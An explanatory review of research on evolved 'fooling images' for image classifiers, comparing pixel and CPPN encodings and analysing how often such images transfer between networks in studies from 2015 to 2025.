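# Do evolved fooling images transfer between neural networks, and does the genetic encoding matter?

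## Fooling images, the two encodings and what counts as transfer

A fooling image is an image that people cannot recognise as any object but that an image classifier assigns to a class, often with high confidence. An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as starfish, baseball or remote control. The last step of the network, a function called softmax, divides a total confidence of one among the classes, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The usual lists have no entry for "none of these", so even a picture with no recognisable object gets a label, but this doesn't explain why the score for that label can be as high as 99%.

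Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) introduced the term "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2015. The paper describes a search that evolves pictures until a network labels them with near certainty. The source network is the one whose scores guide the search. An unseen network is one that the search never queried and that is used only to test the finished pictures. Pictures transfer if they also fool an unseen network.

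Fooling images differ from the better-known adversarial examples. An adversarial example starts as a real photograph that the network labels correctly, say of a lion, and is then altered so slightly that people notice nothing, but the network's label changes to "library". The search for a fooling image starts from noise or a crude pattern instead, and no object need appear at any stage. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), who re-ran and extended the 2015 experiments in *SPOOF*, consider this in some respects the more severe failure, because the network gives confident labels in regions of the space of possible images that have no connection to natural pictures. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) nevertheless classifies the evolved images as "false positive" adversarial attacks. The grouping is reasonable, but it complicates the question of transfer, since a finding about slightly altered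 photographs may not hold for images that did not start as photographs.

### The evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes randomly altered copies of them, and retains the copies that score better on a measure called fitness. Here the candidates are images, and an image's fitness is the source network's confidence that the image belongs to some class. The algorithm uses only these scores and has no access to the network's weights, which makes it a black-box method.

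Nguyen and colleagues wanted an image for every class, and they ran all the searches at once with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in its general form. MAP-Elites keeps an archive with one slot for each kind of solution the user wants, and each slot holds the best solution of that kind so far. For fooling images each slot is a class. The loop runs like this:

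1. Generate some images at random, score them with the network, and fill the slots.
2. Pick an image from the archive at random and copy it.
3. Mutate the copy, that is, change it in some random way.
4. Feed the mutated copy to the network and read off its score for every class.
5. Wherever the copy scores higher than the current champion of a class, put the copy in that slot and discard the champion. Return to step 2.

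In the general algorithm an offspring competes for a single slot, but in the fooling experiments it competes for every slot, because the network scores each image for every class anyway. Suppose the archive's baseball image scores 0.40 for baseball, and a mutated copy scores only 0.35 for baseball but 0.22 for starfish, where the best image so far has 0.15. The copy doesn't replace the baseball image, but it takes over the starfish slot. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching, and they cite an experiment in which it produced better solutions than a separate search for each slot. The fooling result doesn't seem to depend on goal switching, since Nguyen and colleagues report, without showing the data, that single-class searches gave the same outcome.

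Because of goal switching, many images in one archive share ancestors. In one run, a single type of picture scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another type for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Other runs produced different pictures for the same animals.

### Direct encoding and CPPNs

Mutation acts on a stored description of the image, the genome, and the encoding is the rule that turns a genome into pixels.

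With a direct encoding, the genome is the list of pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues used two standard datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels with one grey value each, so the genome has 784 numbers. ImageNet contains 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and for it they evolved images of 256 × 256 pixels with three values each (hue, saturation and brightness), or 196,608 numbers. Each number starts at a random value between 0 and 255. To mutate an image, the program selects each number with a probability of 10%, which halves every 1,000 generations, and changes the selected numbers independently. Neighbouring pixels therefore change independently too, and the resulting images look like television static.

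An indirect encoding stores a procedure for making the image, so that one element of the genome can affect many parts of the picture. The procedure here is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, explain how it works: the CPPN is a small neural network that takes the coordinates of one pixel as input and returns the colour of that pixel, and running it over every position paints the whole image. (The experiment thus involves two networks with quite different jobs. The CPPN draws, and the classifier scores.)

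The drawings are regular because of the functions inside the CPPN. A sine rises and falls as a coordinate grows, which gives repetition. A Gaussian, the bell curve, has the same value at x and −x, which gives left-right symmetry. In the fooling experiments, each node could be a sine, a Gaussian, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) or a linear function. Evolution chose the functions, the connections and their weights. It started from networks without hidden nodes and added nodes as the search went on, so simple pictures came first.

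A CPPN with two hidden nodes is small enough to work by hand. Let x and y run from −1 to 1, and take the Gaussian in the form that Kumar and colleagues give, G(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1. It equals 1 at the centre and falls off equally on both sides. Let the brightness of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, be

b(x, y) = ½ + ¼ G(x) + ¼ sin(2πy).

A small example image has three columns, at x = −1, 0 and 1, and four rows, at y = −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The Gaussian is 1 in the middle column and 2e^(−1) − 1, about −0.26, in the outer ones. The sine is 1, −1, 1 and −1 in the four rows. The middle pixel of the first row therefore has brightness 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.00, and the pixels beside it have 0.5 − 0.07 + 0.25 = 0.68. The same sum gives the brightness in the other rows.

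| Row | Original image | CPPN, one weight changed | Direct encoding, one number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = −0.75 | 0.68, 1.00, 0.68 | 0.26, 0.57, 0.26 | 0.68, 1.00, 0.68 |
| y = −0.25 | 0.18, 0.50, 0.18 | 0.26, 0.57, 0.26 | 0.18, 0.90, 0.18 |
| y = 0.25 | 0.68, 1.00, 0.68 | 0.61, 0.93, 0.61 | 0.68, 1.00, 0.68 |
| y = 0.75 | 0.18, 0.50, 0.18 | 0.61, 0.93, 0.61 | 0.18, 0.50, 0.18 |

If a mutation changes one weight, the multiplier of y, from 2π to π, the sine takes the values −0.71, −0.71, 0.71 and 0.71, and all twelve pixels change. The stripes become a dark half and a light half, but each row is still symmetric from left to right. A direct encoding of the original picture stores twelve separate numbers, so changing one of them, such as the middle of the second row from 0.50 to 0.90, alters only that pixel. In the real experiments, a mutation of the direct encoding changed many numbers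 at once, on average about 19,700 at the start of an ImageNet run, but these changes were independent, so they added more noise.

The CPPN encoding makes regular images likely but doesn't guarantee them. People on the website Picbreeder had bred a CPPN that draws a skull, selecting images by eye. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in this CPPN, the skull changed in an orderly way and usually stayed symmetrical. They also trained a second CPPN to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Changing a single weight in that CPPN nearly always broke the symmetry.

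### Confidence on the source network

On MNIST, the two encodings did equally well. The source network was LeNet, a small digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, and its median confidence in the evolved images reached 99.99% within 200 generations under either encoding. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it had been trained on only 60,000 digits, and they next tried ImageNet. Their source network there was AlexNet, an image classifier whose top prediction was wrong on 42.6% of test photographs.

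On ImageNet, the directly encoded images had a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, while the CPPN images had a median of 88.11% after only 5,000. Both medians come from five independent runs. Some directly encoded images did better, reaching 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs was 60.3% across all 50,000 validation images and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly, so the typical CPPN image scored about as high as a correctly labelled photograph.

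The CPPN search was less successful at fooling the network with images for dogs and cats, which ImageNet divides into many breeds. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network has seen more training pictures of these animals, so it may be harder to fool about them. Alternatively, an image that scores well for one spaniel breed may also score well for another, so softmax splits the confidence between them.

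The authors had hoped that CPPNs would produce recognisable pictures, as they had on Picbreeder. Instead, they mostly produced patterns with a few features of the target class. The starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball image has red stitching on white. The authors judged that a person would not name the object unprompted, but could often see the connection once told the label.

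The direct encoding fell behind even though it had more queries. Gupta and colleagues list a population of 400 for both of the original set-ups, which comes to 8,000 queries per class for the direct encoding and 2,000 for CPPNs. The mutation schedule probably held it back more. Mutation starts by changing 10% of the 196,608 numbers, or about 19,661 per copy. If that halves every 1,000 generations, the expected number of changes per copy drops below one at generation 15,000. If the program kept to the published schedule, most copies in the last quarter of the run were identical to their parents. The 21.59% figure is therefore the result of one search with one group of settings, not an upper limit for pixel noise, which reached high confidence in the longer runs of 2025.

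### Measures of transfer and the chance rate

All these scores come from the network that guided the search, so they don't show how another network would label the same images. A transfer test gives the finished images, without further evolution, to a network that played no part in the search and compares the two networks' labels. The 2015 paper did this only for CPPN images. Studies count success in more than one way, so their transfer rates are not interchangeable.

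The loosest count is the top-1 match, the share of images to which the source network and the unseen network give the same highest-scoring label. An image counts regardless of confidence, even if the unseen network gives the shared label a score of 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also use a much stricter count, in which both networks must give the same label a score of 99%. The strict count comes closer to what made fooling images remarkable, which was the high confidence networks had in their labels.

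Another measure is success on the intended label, which means that the unseen network's top label is the class for which the search evolved the image. This usually gives the same result as a top-1 match, but the two can differ when the search did poorly on the source network. For example, the search may keep an image as its best "starfish" even though the source network scores it 8% for starfish and 30% for "velvet", its top label. If the unseen network's top label is also "velvet", the image is a top-1 match but fails on the intended label. This can't happen when the source network's score for the intended class is above 50%, because no other class can then score higher. The two measures would therefore differ mainly on the directly encoded images of 2015, whose median score was 21.59%, and a comparison of the two encodings could depend on which measure is used.

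Each of these rates should be compared with the rate expected by chance. Suppose there is one image for each of 1,000 classes, and the unseen network's labels are unrelated to the intended ones. If the network labels a share q_k of the images as class k, the one image intended as class k has probability q_k of receiving that label. The expected number of successes is therefore the sum of q_k over all classes. The shares add up to one, so the expected number is one success in 1,000 images, or 0.1%.

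The rate of chance matches doesn't depend on how skewed the labels are. A network that labelled every image "quilt" would be right once, on the quilt image, and a network that spread its labels evenly would also be right once on average. MNIST has ten classes, so the chance rate there is 10%, and a match is much weaker evidence of transfer.

For top-1 matches, the chance rate also depends on how the source network's top labels are spread over the classes, which may be uneven. If p_k is the share of images that the source network labels k, the chance rate is the sum of p_k × q_k. This is still 0.1% when every class has an equal share of the source labels. But if both networks labelled a tenth of the images "velvet", that label alone would produce matches on 1% of them by chance. Again, the risk is greatest for images that fooled the source network badly.

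A transfer rate of several per cent on ImageNet would still be far above chance for images that the source network gives their intended labels. It would show that the two networks respond to something in common, whether a fine texture or just a colour. The estimate would be less precise than the number of images suggests, though, because images in an archive can be related. If the images for three lizards are variants of one pattern, an unseen network will probably treat them alike, so a thousand images amount to fewer than a thousand independent trials. Also, unless a test of the two encodings uses images that score equally high on the source network, a higher transfer rate for CPPN images could mean only that they were better fooling images to begin with.

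## The 2015 test of CPPN images on a second network

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether separately trained networks learn the same features for a class. If they do, an image that fools one network should often fool another. To find out, they evolved CPPN fooling images on one network and tested them on a second. The main paper has only two short paragraphs on this test, and the details are in *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. This test seems to be the only published measurement of how often these images transfer.

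### Two networks with the same architecture

Two networks with the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) and the same training data still end up with different weights, because training starts from random weights. Nguyen and colleagues used one such pair, A and B, for each dataset. They evolved 300 images on each MNIST network and 1,000 on each ImageNet network, then tested every image on the other network in the pair.

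| Measure | MNIST, A to B | MNIST, B to A | MNIST average | ImageNet, A to B | ImageNet, B to A | ImageNet average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 match | 48.7% | 43.3% | 46.0% | 65.9% | 62.8% | 64.4% |
| Top-1 match, both scores at least 99% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 7.2% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Matches that scored higher on the source network | 95.9% | 88.5% | 92.2% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 96.6% |

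About 30 of 300 MNIST images would match by chance, but the actual counts were 146 and 130. On ImageNet, about one of 1,000 images would match by chance, but the two networks agreed on 659 and 628. Shared ancestry among the images makes the percentages less precise, but it can't explain a difference between one match and more than 600.

The 99% row gives the share of all images, not just of matches, that received a score of at least 99% from both networks. The percentage must be out of all images because 27.3% is 82 of 300, and no whole number of the 146 or 130 matches gives that percentage. Among the matches alone, the share was about 59% on MNIST and 9% on ImageNet.

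Most matches scored higher on the source network, which is unsurprising because the search selected each image for its score there. Part of that score probably depended on quirks of that network. The last row of the table shows only which network gave the higher score, so a fall in confidence from 99.99% to 99.98% counts the same as a fall to 40%.

The paper's wording is stronger than its table in two places. The main text states that some images received at least 99.99% from both networks, but the table uses a threshold of 99%. Both can be true, but 27.3% and 6.1% are only upper limits on the share of images that reached 99.99%. The supplement states that at least 92.18% of the matches scored higher on the source network, but that figure is the average of the two MNIST directions, and the share for images evolved on MNIST network B was only 88.5%.

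Nguyen and colleagues conclude that evolution finds patterns that indicate a class to several independently trained networks, and that images the two networks label differently are fine-tuned to the source network. The matching labels support the first claim well. The second is less certain, because the top labels can differ even when the networks' scores are nearly the same. Suppose network A scores an image 30% for one spaniel breed and 28% for another, and network B gives the same two scores the other way round. The image then counts as a failure to transfer. Roughly 36% of the ImageNet images were mismatches, and the top labels alone can't show how many of them were of this kind.

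### Why ImageNet had more shared labels but less shared confidence

The two ImageNet networks agreed on labels more often than the two MNIST networks, but they were both highly confident on far fewer images. The difference in confidence is easier to explain than the difference in label agreement.

Part of the gap between MNIST and ImageNet comes from the source networks, since an image has to reach 99% there as well as on the unseen network. If the images scored like those in the main experiment, where the median was 99.99% on MNIST and 88.11% on ImageNet, at least half of the MNIST images reached 99% on their source network, and at most half of the ImageNet images did. But this can't explain the whole gap. If exactly half of the ImageNet images reached 99% on their source network, about one in eight of those also reached it on the unseen network. On MNIST, the proportion was more than one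 in four, even if every image reached 99% on its source network.

The number of classes also matters. Softmax turns the raw score z of each class into a confidence by the formula

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n)),

where n is the number of classes. Suppose the top class has a raw score 8 units above all the others, which are level with each other. With ten classes, its confidence is 2,981 / (2,981 + 9), or 99.7%. With 1,000 classes it is 2,981 / (2,981 + 999), or 75%. To reach 99%, the top class needs a lead of about 6.8 units on MNIST and 11.5 on ImageNet. It keeps the label, however, with any lead at all. An ImageNet image can therefore lose much of its lead on the unseen network, and with it the high confidence, but still count as a top-1 match.

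In practice, the competing classes don't all score equally, and ImageNet has many similar classes, such as the dog breeds. If even one rival's score before the softmax is one unit below the top class's, the confidence can't exceed 73%. AlexNet was often unsure even on photographs, and Nguyen and colleagues report a median confidence of 33.7% on those it labelled wrongly. A joint score of 99% is therefore a strict test on ImageNet, and the low rate of 6.1% doesn't mean that the unseen network hardly responded to the images.

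The difference in label agreement is harder to explain, and the authors don't try to. Allowing for chance makes the difference larger. If chance accounts for agreement on 10% of the MNIST images, the networks agreed on 40% of the rest (36 of 90 percentage points), compared with 64% on ImageNet.

One possible reason is the training data. A digit classifier only has to separate ten arrangements of strokes on a plain background. This may leave its labels for other patterns largely unconstrained, so two networks could label the same pattern differently. ImageNet networks have learned from photographs full of colours and textures, some of which CPPN images share. Another possible reason is that the MNIST search succeeded too quickly. Once an image scores 99.99%, its score can barely rise, so a pattern that exploits an oddity of one network can remain the best image for its class. The ImageNet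 searches left most classes with room to improve. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### AlexNet and GoogLeNet

Nguyen and colleagues also tested images across two architectures, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Both were trained on the same ImageNet data, but GoogLeNet was more accurate. Its top label was wrong on 31.3% of test photographs, compared with 42.6% for AlexNet. The researchers evolved 1,000 images on each network. AlexNet gave the same top label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet on 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet.

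The average of 19.0% is still about 190 times the chance rate. Skewed labels alone could produce 173 matches in 1,000 only if both networks favored the same single label and each gave it to roughly two images in five, which is unlikely given that the searches succeeded for most classes. The difference of 3.4 percentage points between the two directions is too small to show that images from the more accurate network transfer better. Even with 1,000 independent images in each set, it would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

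However, 19.0% is low compared with how often the two networks gave ordinary photographs the same label. AlexNet labelled 57.4% of the test photographs correctly and GoogLeNet 68.7%. These shares add up to 126.1%, so both networks must have been right, and therefore agreed, on at least 26.1% of the photographs. They probably agreed on far more.

The ImageNet pair in the same-architecture test appears to have been two AlexNets, so the closest comparison is between the 64.4% for that pair and the 17.3% of AlexNet images that GoogLeNet labelled the same way. The drop suggests that most of the images that fool a second AlexNet rely on something specific to the architecture or its training settings, while a smaller group relies on something both designs have learned, presumably from the photographs they share. But we can't find the sizes of these groups by subtracting one percentage from the other,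 because the authors don't report giving one set of images to both a second AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and the two architectures differ in many respects.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, studied how far networks agree on a wider range of inputs. They picked three random training photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and had two trained networks label 2,500 points on the plane of images that passes through all three. Most of these points are blends of the photographs. Averaged over 500 such planes, two training runs of ResNet-18 agreed on 83.7% of points, and two runs of VGG-19 agreed on 80.9% with the standard training method. Both are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Two runs of a vision transformer, a quite different design, agreed on 75.1%. Networks from different families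 agreed less than repeated runs of one convolutional architecture.

This supports the idea that architecture affects how a network labels unfamiliar images, but the drop is larger than that idea would predict. AlexNet and GoogLeNet are both convolutional, and Somepalli and colleagues found that convolutional networks of different designs had very similar decision regions. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is the choice of images. Blends of photographs stay fairly close to the training data, whereas an evolved image can be far from any photograph, and the search selected it for an extreme score on one network. The number of classes may also contribute, since two networks can agree more easily with ten labels than with 1,000.

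The cross-architecture result comes from a single pair of networks, which is too few to tell whether 19% is typical. Nguyen and colleagues give no confidence scores for the 380 matching images, and the unseen network may have given some of them low scores. They also tested different architectures only on ImageNet. The main text's mention of tests on both datasets refers to pairs with the same architecture.

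*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) fills some of these gaps. The researchers needed fooling images that work on many networks for an experiment with human participants. Nguyen supplied 10,000 images from ten runs of the evolutionary algorithm. The researchers screened them on ten ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and two versions of ResNet, and chose 20 images to which at least nine networks gave the same label, with a median confidence of 92.61%. The first author checked the images beforehand to exclude any that depicted the object.

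Some evolved images therefore fool many architectures with high confidence, which the 2015 results left open. The 20 images chosen from 10,000 don't give a transfer rate, because Dujmović and colleagues wanted a small set of stimuli and don't report how many images met their criterion. They also don't name the encoding used in the ten runs, although the chosen images had visible features that participants could use to suggest labels, which suggests they were CPPN images. The selection also favoured transfer. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on these images more than 90% of the time, but agreed less often on ten CPPN images from an earlier experiment, which the researchers had not selected for transfer.

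### Similar designs for the digits 9, 6 and 2

On MNIST, the images for the digits 9, 6 and 2 fooled both networks most often. The supplement shows examples from independent runs, all scoring at least 99% on both networks. For each digit, separate runs produced similar designs. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that evolution converges on patterns that more than one network associates with the digit.

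Recurring features also appeared in a larger set of 500 CPPN images from 50 runs on MNIST. Images for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half, where a handwritten 2 often has its base, and images for 1 tended to have vertical bars. The patterns for 3 and 8 were often alike. The authors point out that one can draw an 8 by mirroring a 3, so the network may have learned some features common to both. These observations make it plausible that the images contain crude but real traces of the digits. If they do, it would be natural for another network trained on the same digits to respond to them.

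The similarity between runs could also come partly from the encoding. Every CPPN search starts from simple patterns, so independent runs begin with much the same small repertoire. If one of these early patterns already scores highly for a digit, many runs will find it. The examples in the figure aren't enough to resolve this, because they include only images that both networks scored at 99% or more. Linking the designs to transfer would also require checking whether the images that failed on the unseen network lacked these features.

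Singling out three digits raises another problem. The overall chance rate is 10%, but the rate for one digit depends on how often the unseen network uses that label. If a network labels 30% of all strange patterns as 2, 30% of the images evolved for 2 will match by chance. A fair comparison would set the success rate of the "2" images against the share of all the images that were labelled 2, but the paper gives neither that share nor separate rates for each digit. If the 300 images included 30 for each digit, the three favoured digits accounted for 90 images, enough in principle to supply all 82 with shared high confidence. The average of 27.3% may therefore combine a few digits whose images transferred very well with several whose images hardly transferred.

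### The missing test of pixel noise

Nguyen and colleagues tested no directly encoded images on a second network. Many CPPN images transferred, but without a rate for directly encoded images to compare with 46.0%, 64.4% or 19.0%, the experiment can't show whether CPPN images transfer better, equally well or worse. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim to have ranked the encodings. They conclude in the main text that the CPPN search exploits "some general properties" of the networks, but a search with the direct encoding might exploit general properties too.

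MNIST was well suited to comparing how well the two encodings transfer. Both had done equally well on LeNet, so a difference in transfer could hardly have come from a difference in source scores. The study already included a second MNIST network, so the comparison would only have required testing the finished noise images on it. The comparison would have been harder on ImageNet, where most noise images scored much lower, but the noise images for the 45 classes that reached 99% would have been enough to reveal a difference as large as that between 64% and 20%.

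There is some theoretical reason to expect a difference. Somepalli and colleagues prove a result about images whose pixel values are all independent and random, which is how a directly encoded search begins. Let f(x) be one output of the network, between 0 and 1, for an image x with n pixel values, also between 0 and 1. Suppose that the output can't change too steeply:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) ‖x − y‖ for any two images x and y.

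Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the images, which is √n for an all-black and an all-white image, and L sets the steepness. Then the output for a random image lies within t of the median output with a probability of at least

1 − L e^(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

For the ImageNet images, n is 196,608. If L = 50, the network's output can go from 0 to 1 over a fiftieth of the distance between black and white. The formula then implies that at least 99.7% of random images produce outputs within 0.1 of the median.

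A noise image with a high score for "starfish" would thus be a rare exception on its source network. An unseen network would probably score it like any other static, unless the image was an exception there too. This would make transfer unlikely for noise, but the argument has two weak points. First, real networks may be much steeper. With L = 500 the formula guarantees nothing at this value of t, and adversarial examples show that tiny changes can have large effects. Second, and more importantly, the result concerns typical random images, while evolution selects atypical ones. Only a test with evolved noise images could show whether two networks share the same exceptions.

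## Evolved pixel images: the 2025 re-run and sparse fooling images

In 2015, most noise images for ImageNet classes barely fooled the network they were evolved on, so there was little to transfer. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues repeated both the pixel and CPPN searches on AlexNet and ran them on two newer ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 (a much deeper convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer). With enough queries, pixel noise fooled all three networks about as well as CPPN patterns did, or better. But Gupta and colleagues report no test of whether these images also fool networks other than the one they were evolved on.

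### Both encodings with equal numbers of queries

Gupta and colleagues ran each search with roughly the 2015 settings and again with a larger budget. The larger runs used a population of 1,000 images for 50,000 generations, or 50,000 queries per class for either encoding. The table gives the median confidence in the intended class over 1,000 classes and five runs.

| Source network | CPPN, 2,000 queries | Direct, 8,000 queries | CPPN, 50,000 queries | Direct, 50,000 queries |
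|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 25.89% | 99.15% | 99.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 28.67% | 81.82% | 79.51% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 95.08% | 92.41% | 99.49% |

With the old settings, the AlexNet results are close to the original 88.11% and 21.59%, so the re-run reproduces the gap between the encodings. The gap disappears with 50,000 queries, so it largely reflected the search budget. On AlexNet, CPPNs reach a high score sooner, but noise images eventually reach one too. On ViT-B/16, the noise images scored higher even in the short runs, although they had four times as many queries.

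Extra queries may not be the whole explanation. The 2015 mutation schedule nearly stops mutation late in a run, so another 30,000 generations under it would achieve almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues don't give a mutation schedule for their longer runs. Either the larger population accounts for most of the difference, or the program kept mutating for longer.

The re-run also makes transfer easier to measure. In the short AlexNet runs, the direct encoding succeeded for only 65.40% of the classes, where success apparently meant that an image's top label was the intended one. About a third of the noise images therefore had the wrong label on their source network, and for these a top-1 match and success on the intended label can differ. In the long runs, the direct encoding succeeded for 99.14% of classes on AlexNet, 96.44% on ResNet-50 and 100% on ViT-B/16, so the two measures would give nearly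 the same result.

### Why equal scores don't imply equal transfer

Two images can get the same score from one network for different reasons. A CPPN can draw things that both people and networks recognise. When Nguyen and colleagues gave a network images that people had bred on Picbreeder, its top label was often related to the breeder's name for the picture. If an evolved CPPN image scores 99% because it contains a crude version of something real, other networks may respond to it for the same reason. A noise image with the same score might depend on thousands of small coincidences in one network's weights, or it might contain faint traces of features that many networks use. We can't tell which from the source network's score.

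Gupta and colleagues infer from the ViT-B/16 results that the space of noise images is full of pictures that this network labels confidently. Noise evolved on AlexNet could still fail a transfer test on ViT-B/16, because the test also requires the right label. If the network's confident labels had nothing to do with the intended classes, they would match them only at the chance rate of 0.1%.

No published study seems to have evolved images with both encodings and tested both sets on unseen networks. Images from the long runs would have been well suited to this test. Three networks, two encodings, five runs and 1,000 classes make 30,000 images, and testing each on the other two networks would take 60,000 evaluations, compared with 50 million for a single long run. The AlexNet images would allow the fairest comparison, because both encodings have medians above 99% there. Making the CPPN images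 takes the most time. A long run on AlexNet took 73.8 hours with the CPPN encoding, compared with 1.9 hours with the direct encoding.

### A search that changes one pixel value at a time

Gupta and colleagues also introduced a simpler search called SPOOF. It keeps a single image per class instead of a population and starts from a black canvas. At each step, it picks a random pixel and gives one of its three colour channels a random brightness. If the network's confidence in the target class rises, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the old value. It repeats this 50,000 times.

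The median confidence reached 96.85% on AlexNet with only 2.35% of the pixels altered, 98.02% on ResNet-50 with 1.25%, and 99.61% on ViT-B/16 with 3.62%. In a 224 × 224 image, that is roughly 600 to 1,800 pixels. ViT-B/16 was again the easiest to fool, with a median confidence of 95% after 13,700 queries. The method failed for some classes on the other two networks. On AlexNet it succeeded for 89.12% of classes, and the mean confidence was 75.42%, well below the median.

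On ResNet-50, with the same number of queries, SPOOF scored about 16 percentage points higher than the CPPN search and 18 points higher than the direct encoding. Changing individual pixels can therefore produce higher scores on this network than the 79.51% reached with dense noise.

SPOOF worked best from a black starting canvas, a little more slowly from white, and worst from random noise. Gupta and colleagues conclude that high-confidence fooling doesn't depend on a structured image or a particular starting point. This holds for the source network, but a second network might respond quite differently to the few coloured dots on black, and the paper gives no results on that.

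### Sparse fooling images

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) tested transfer for images of a similar kind in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* They wanted fooling images without the traces of the target object that CPPN images still contain. Their sparse fooling images are a single colour with a few altered pixels, often only five.

They made these images in two ways. One uses differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm for lists of numbers. For a colour image, each candidate stores five numbers per altered pixel: two for its position and three for its colour. The program makes a new candidate v from three randomly chosen members of the population, a, b and c:

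v = a + 0.5 (b − c).

If the network gives v a higher score for the target class than the candidate it would replace, v replaces that candidate. For the main experiments, Kumano and colleagues used 500 candidates and 3,000 rounds, or about 1.5 million queries per image. The other method starts from a photograph and uses the network's gradients to find a sparse image that produces activity in the network's deep layers similar to the photograph's. It needs access to the weights and doesn't fix the number of altered pixels in advance.

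A linear classifier with two classes shows why a handful of pixels can be enough. Let dᵢ be the weight of pixel i for the first class minus its weight for the second. If we take a black image and turn k pixels up to full brightness R, the confidence in the first class is at least M when

R × (sum of dᵢ over the k pixels) ≥ ln(M / (1 − M)).

The right-hand side grows slowly, from 2.2 at 90% confidence to 4.6 at 99%, so about twice as many equally useful pixels are enough to raise the confidence from 90% to 99%. Kumano and colleagues derive related conditions for a network with one hidden layer and for a kernel method, which classifies an image by its weighted similarity to the training images.

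By the same formula, pixel exploits can transfer between linear classifiers, provided training has given both similar weights at the chosen pixels. If R = 1 and five pixels each have dᵢ = 0.5, the sum is 2.5 and the confidence is 92%. If a second classifier has dᵢ = 0.3 at the same five positions, the sum is 1.5 and the confidence is 82%, so the image still gets the same label. If the second classifier's weights at those positions are unrelated to the first's, positive and negative values tend to cancel, and the confidence is on average no higher than 50%.

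### Transfer between three CIFAR-10 networks

Kumano and colleagues tested transfer on CIFAR-10 with three convolutional networks: VGG16, Network in Network (NiN) and ResNet50. They took the images with five altered pixels that scored at least 90% on their source network and counted how many also scored at least 90% on another.

| Source network | Images | At least 90% on VGG16 | At least 90% on NiN | At least 90% on ResNet50 |
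|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1,947 | – | 202 (10.4%) | 188 (9.7%) |
| NiN | 1,170 | 338 (28.9%) | – | 110 (9.4%) |
| ResNet50 | 672 | 309 (46.0%) | 213 (31.7%) | – |

(The paper drops the decimals, so its own figures run from 9% to 45%.)

The passage on transfer doesn't name the method that produced the images, but it was almost certainly differential evolution, the only method that fixes the number of pixels at five. The number of images also fits. Kumano and colleagues evolved 50 images for each combination of ten classes and six background colours. On VGG16, the average score was at least 90% for 39 of the 60 combinations, which suggests about 1,950 images, close to the 1,947 that the transfer test began with.

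These figures are the main evidence that pixel-level exploits are not specific to one network. Five pixels chosen for ResNet50 often produced a confident label on VGG16. Images from ResNet50, the hardest of the three networks to fool, transferred best, and images from VGG16, the easiest, transferred worst. Kumano and colleagues suggest that the altered pixels form features that different models learn but people can't recognise.

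However, part of the transfer has a simpler cause, which is that some plain colours already get a high score. ResNet50 labels a completely green image as a plane with 99% confidence. When the search altered five pixels of a green image to produce any other class, ResNet50's average confidence in that class never exceeded 4%. The transfer test included about 50 green images evolved as planes for VGG16 and about 50 for NiN, and ResNet50 would have labelled these as planes without any altered pixels. They could account for about 50 of the 188 successes from VGG16 and 50 of the 110 from NiN. Kumano and colleagues don't state whether the two networks had to give the same label. If the labels could differ, green images evolved for other classes would count too, and the background could explain most of the transfer to ResNet50.

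Plain colours explain less of the highest transfer rate, 46.0% from ResNet50 to VGG16. VGG16 classifies a plain blue image as a plane with 95% confidence, and both networks classify a plain grey image as a ship with 81% confidence. About 100 of the 672 evolved images were blue planes or grey ships. Even if all of those transferred, about 209 of the other 572 (37%) also did.

NiN gives the cleanest test because it never scores a plain colour above 50% for any class. The altered pixels must therefore have raised the scores of the 213 images from ResNet50 and the 202 from VGG16 that reached 90% on NiN. However, one well-chosen pixel on a grey, white or blue background was enough to raise NiN's average score for "plane" to 93% or more, so some pixels chosen for another network could have the same effect by luck. There was no control with five random pixels to test this.

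Across all six directions, 18% of the tests succeeded, close to the 19.0% for CPPN images between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The similar rates don't show that the encodings transfer equally well, because the tests differed. The sparse images had to reach 90% on both networks, which is stricter than a top-1 match, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, which makes agreement easier. The search stores each altered pixel separately, as a direct encoding does, but it stores only 25 numbers in all, and 99.5% of the picture is one flat colour. The result therefore shows that a few isolated pixels can affect several networks in the same way. Dense static, with every pixel set independently, could behave differently.

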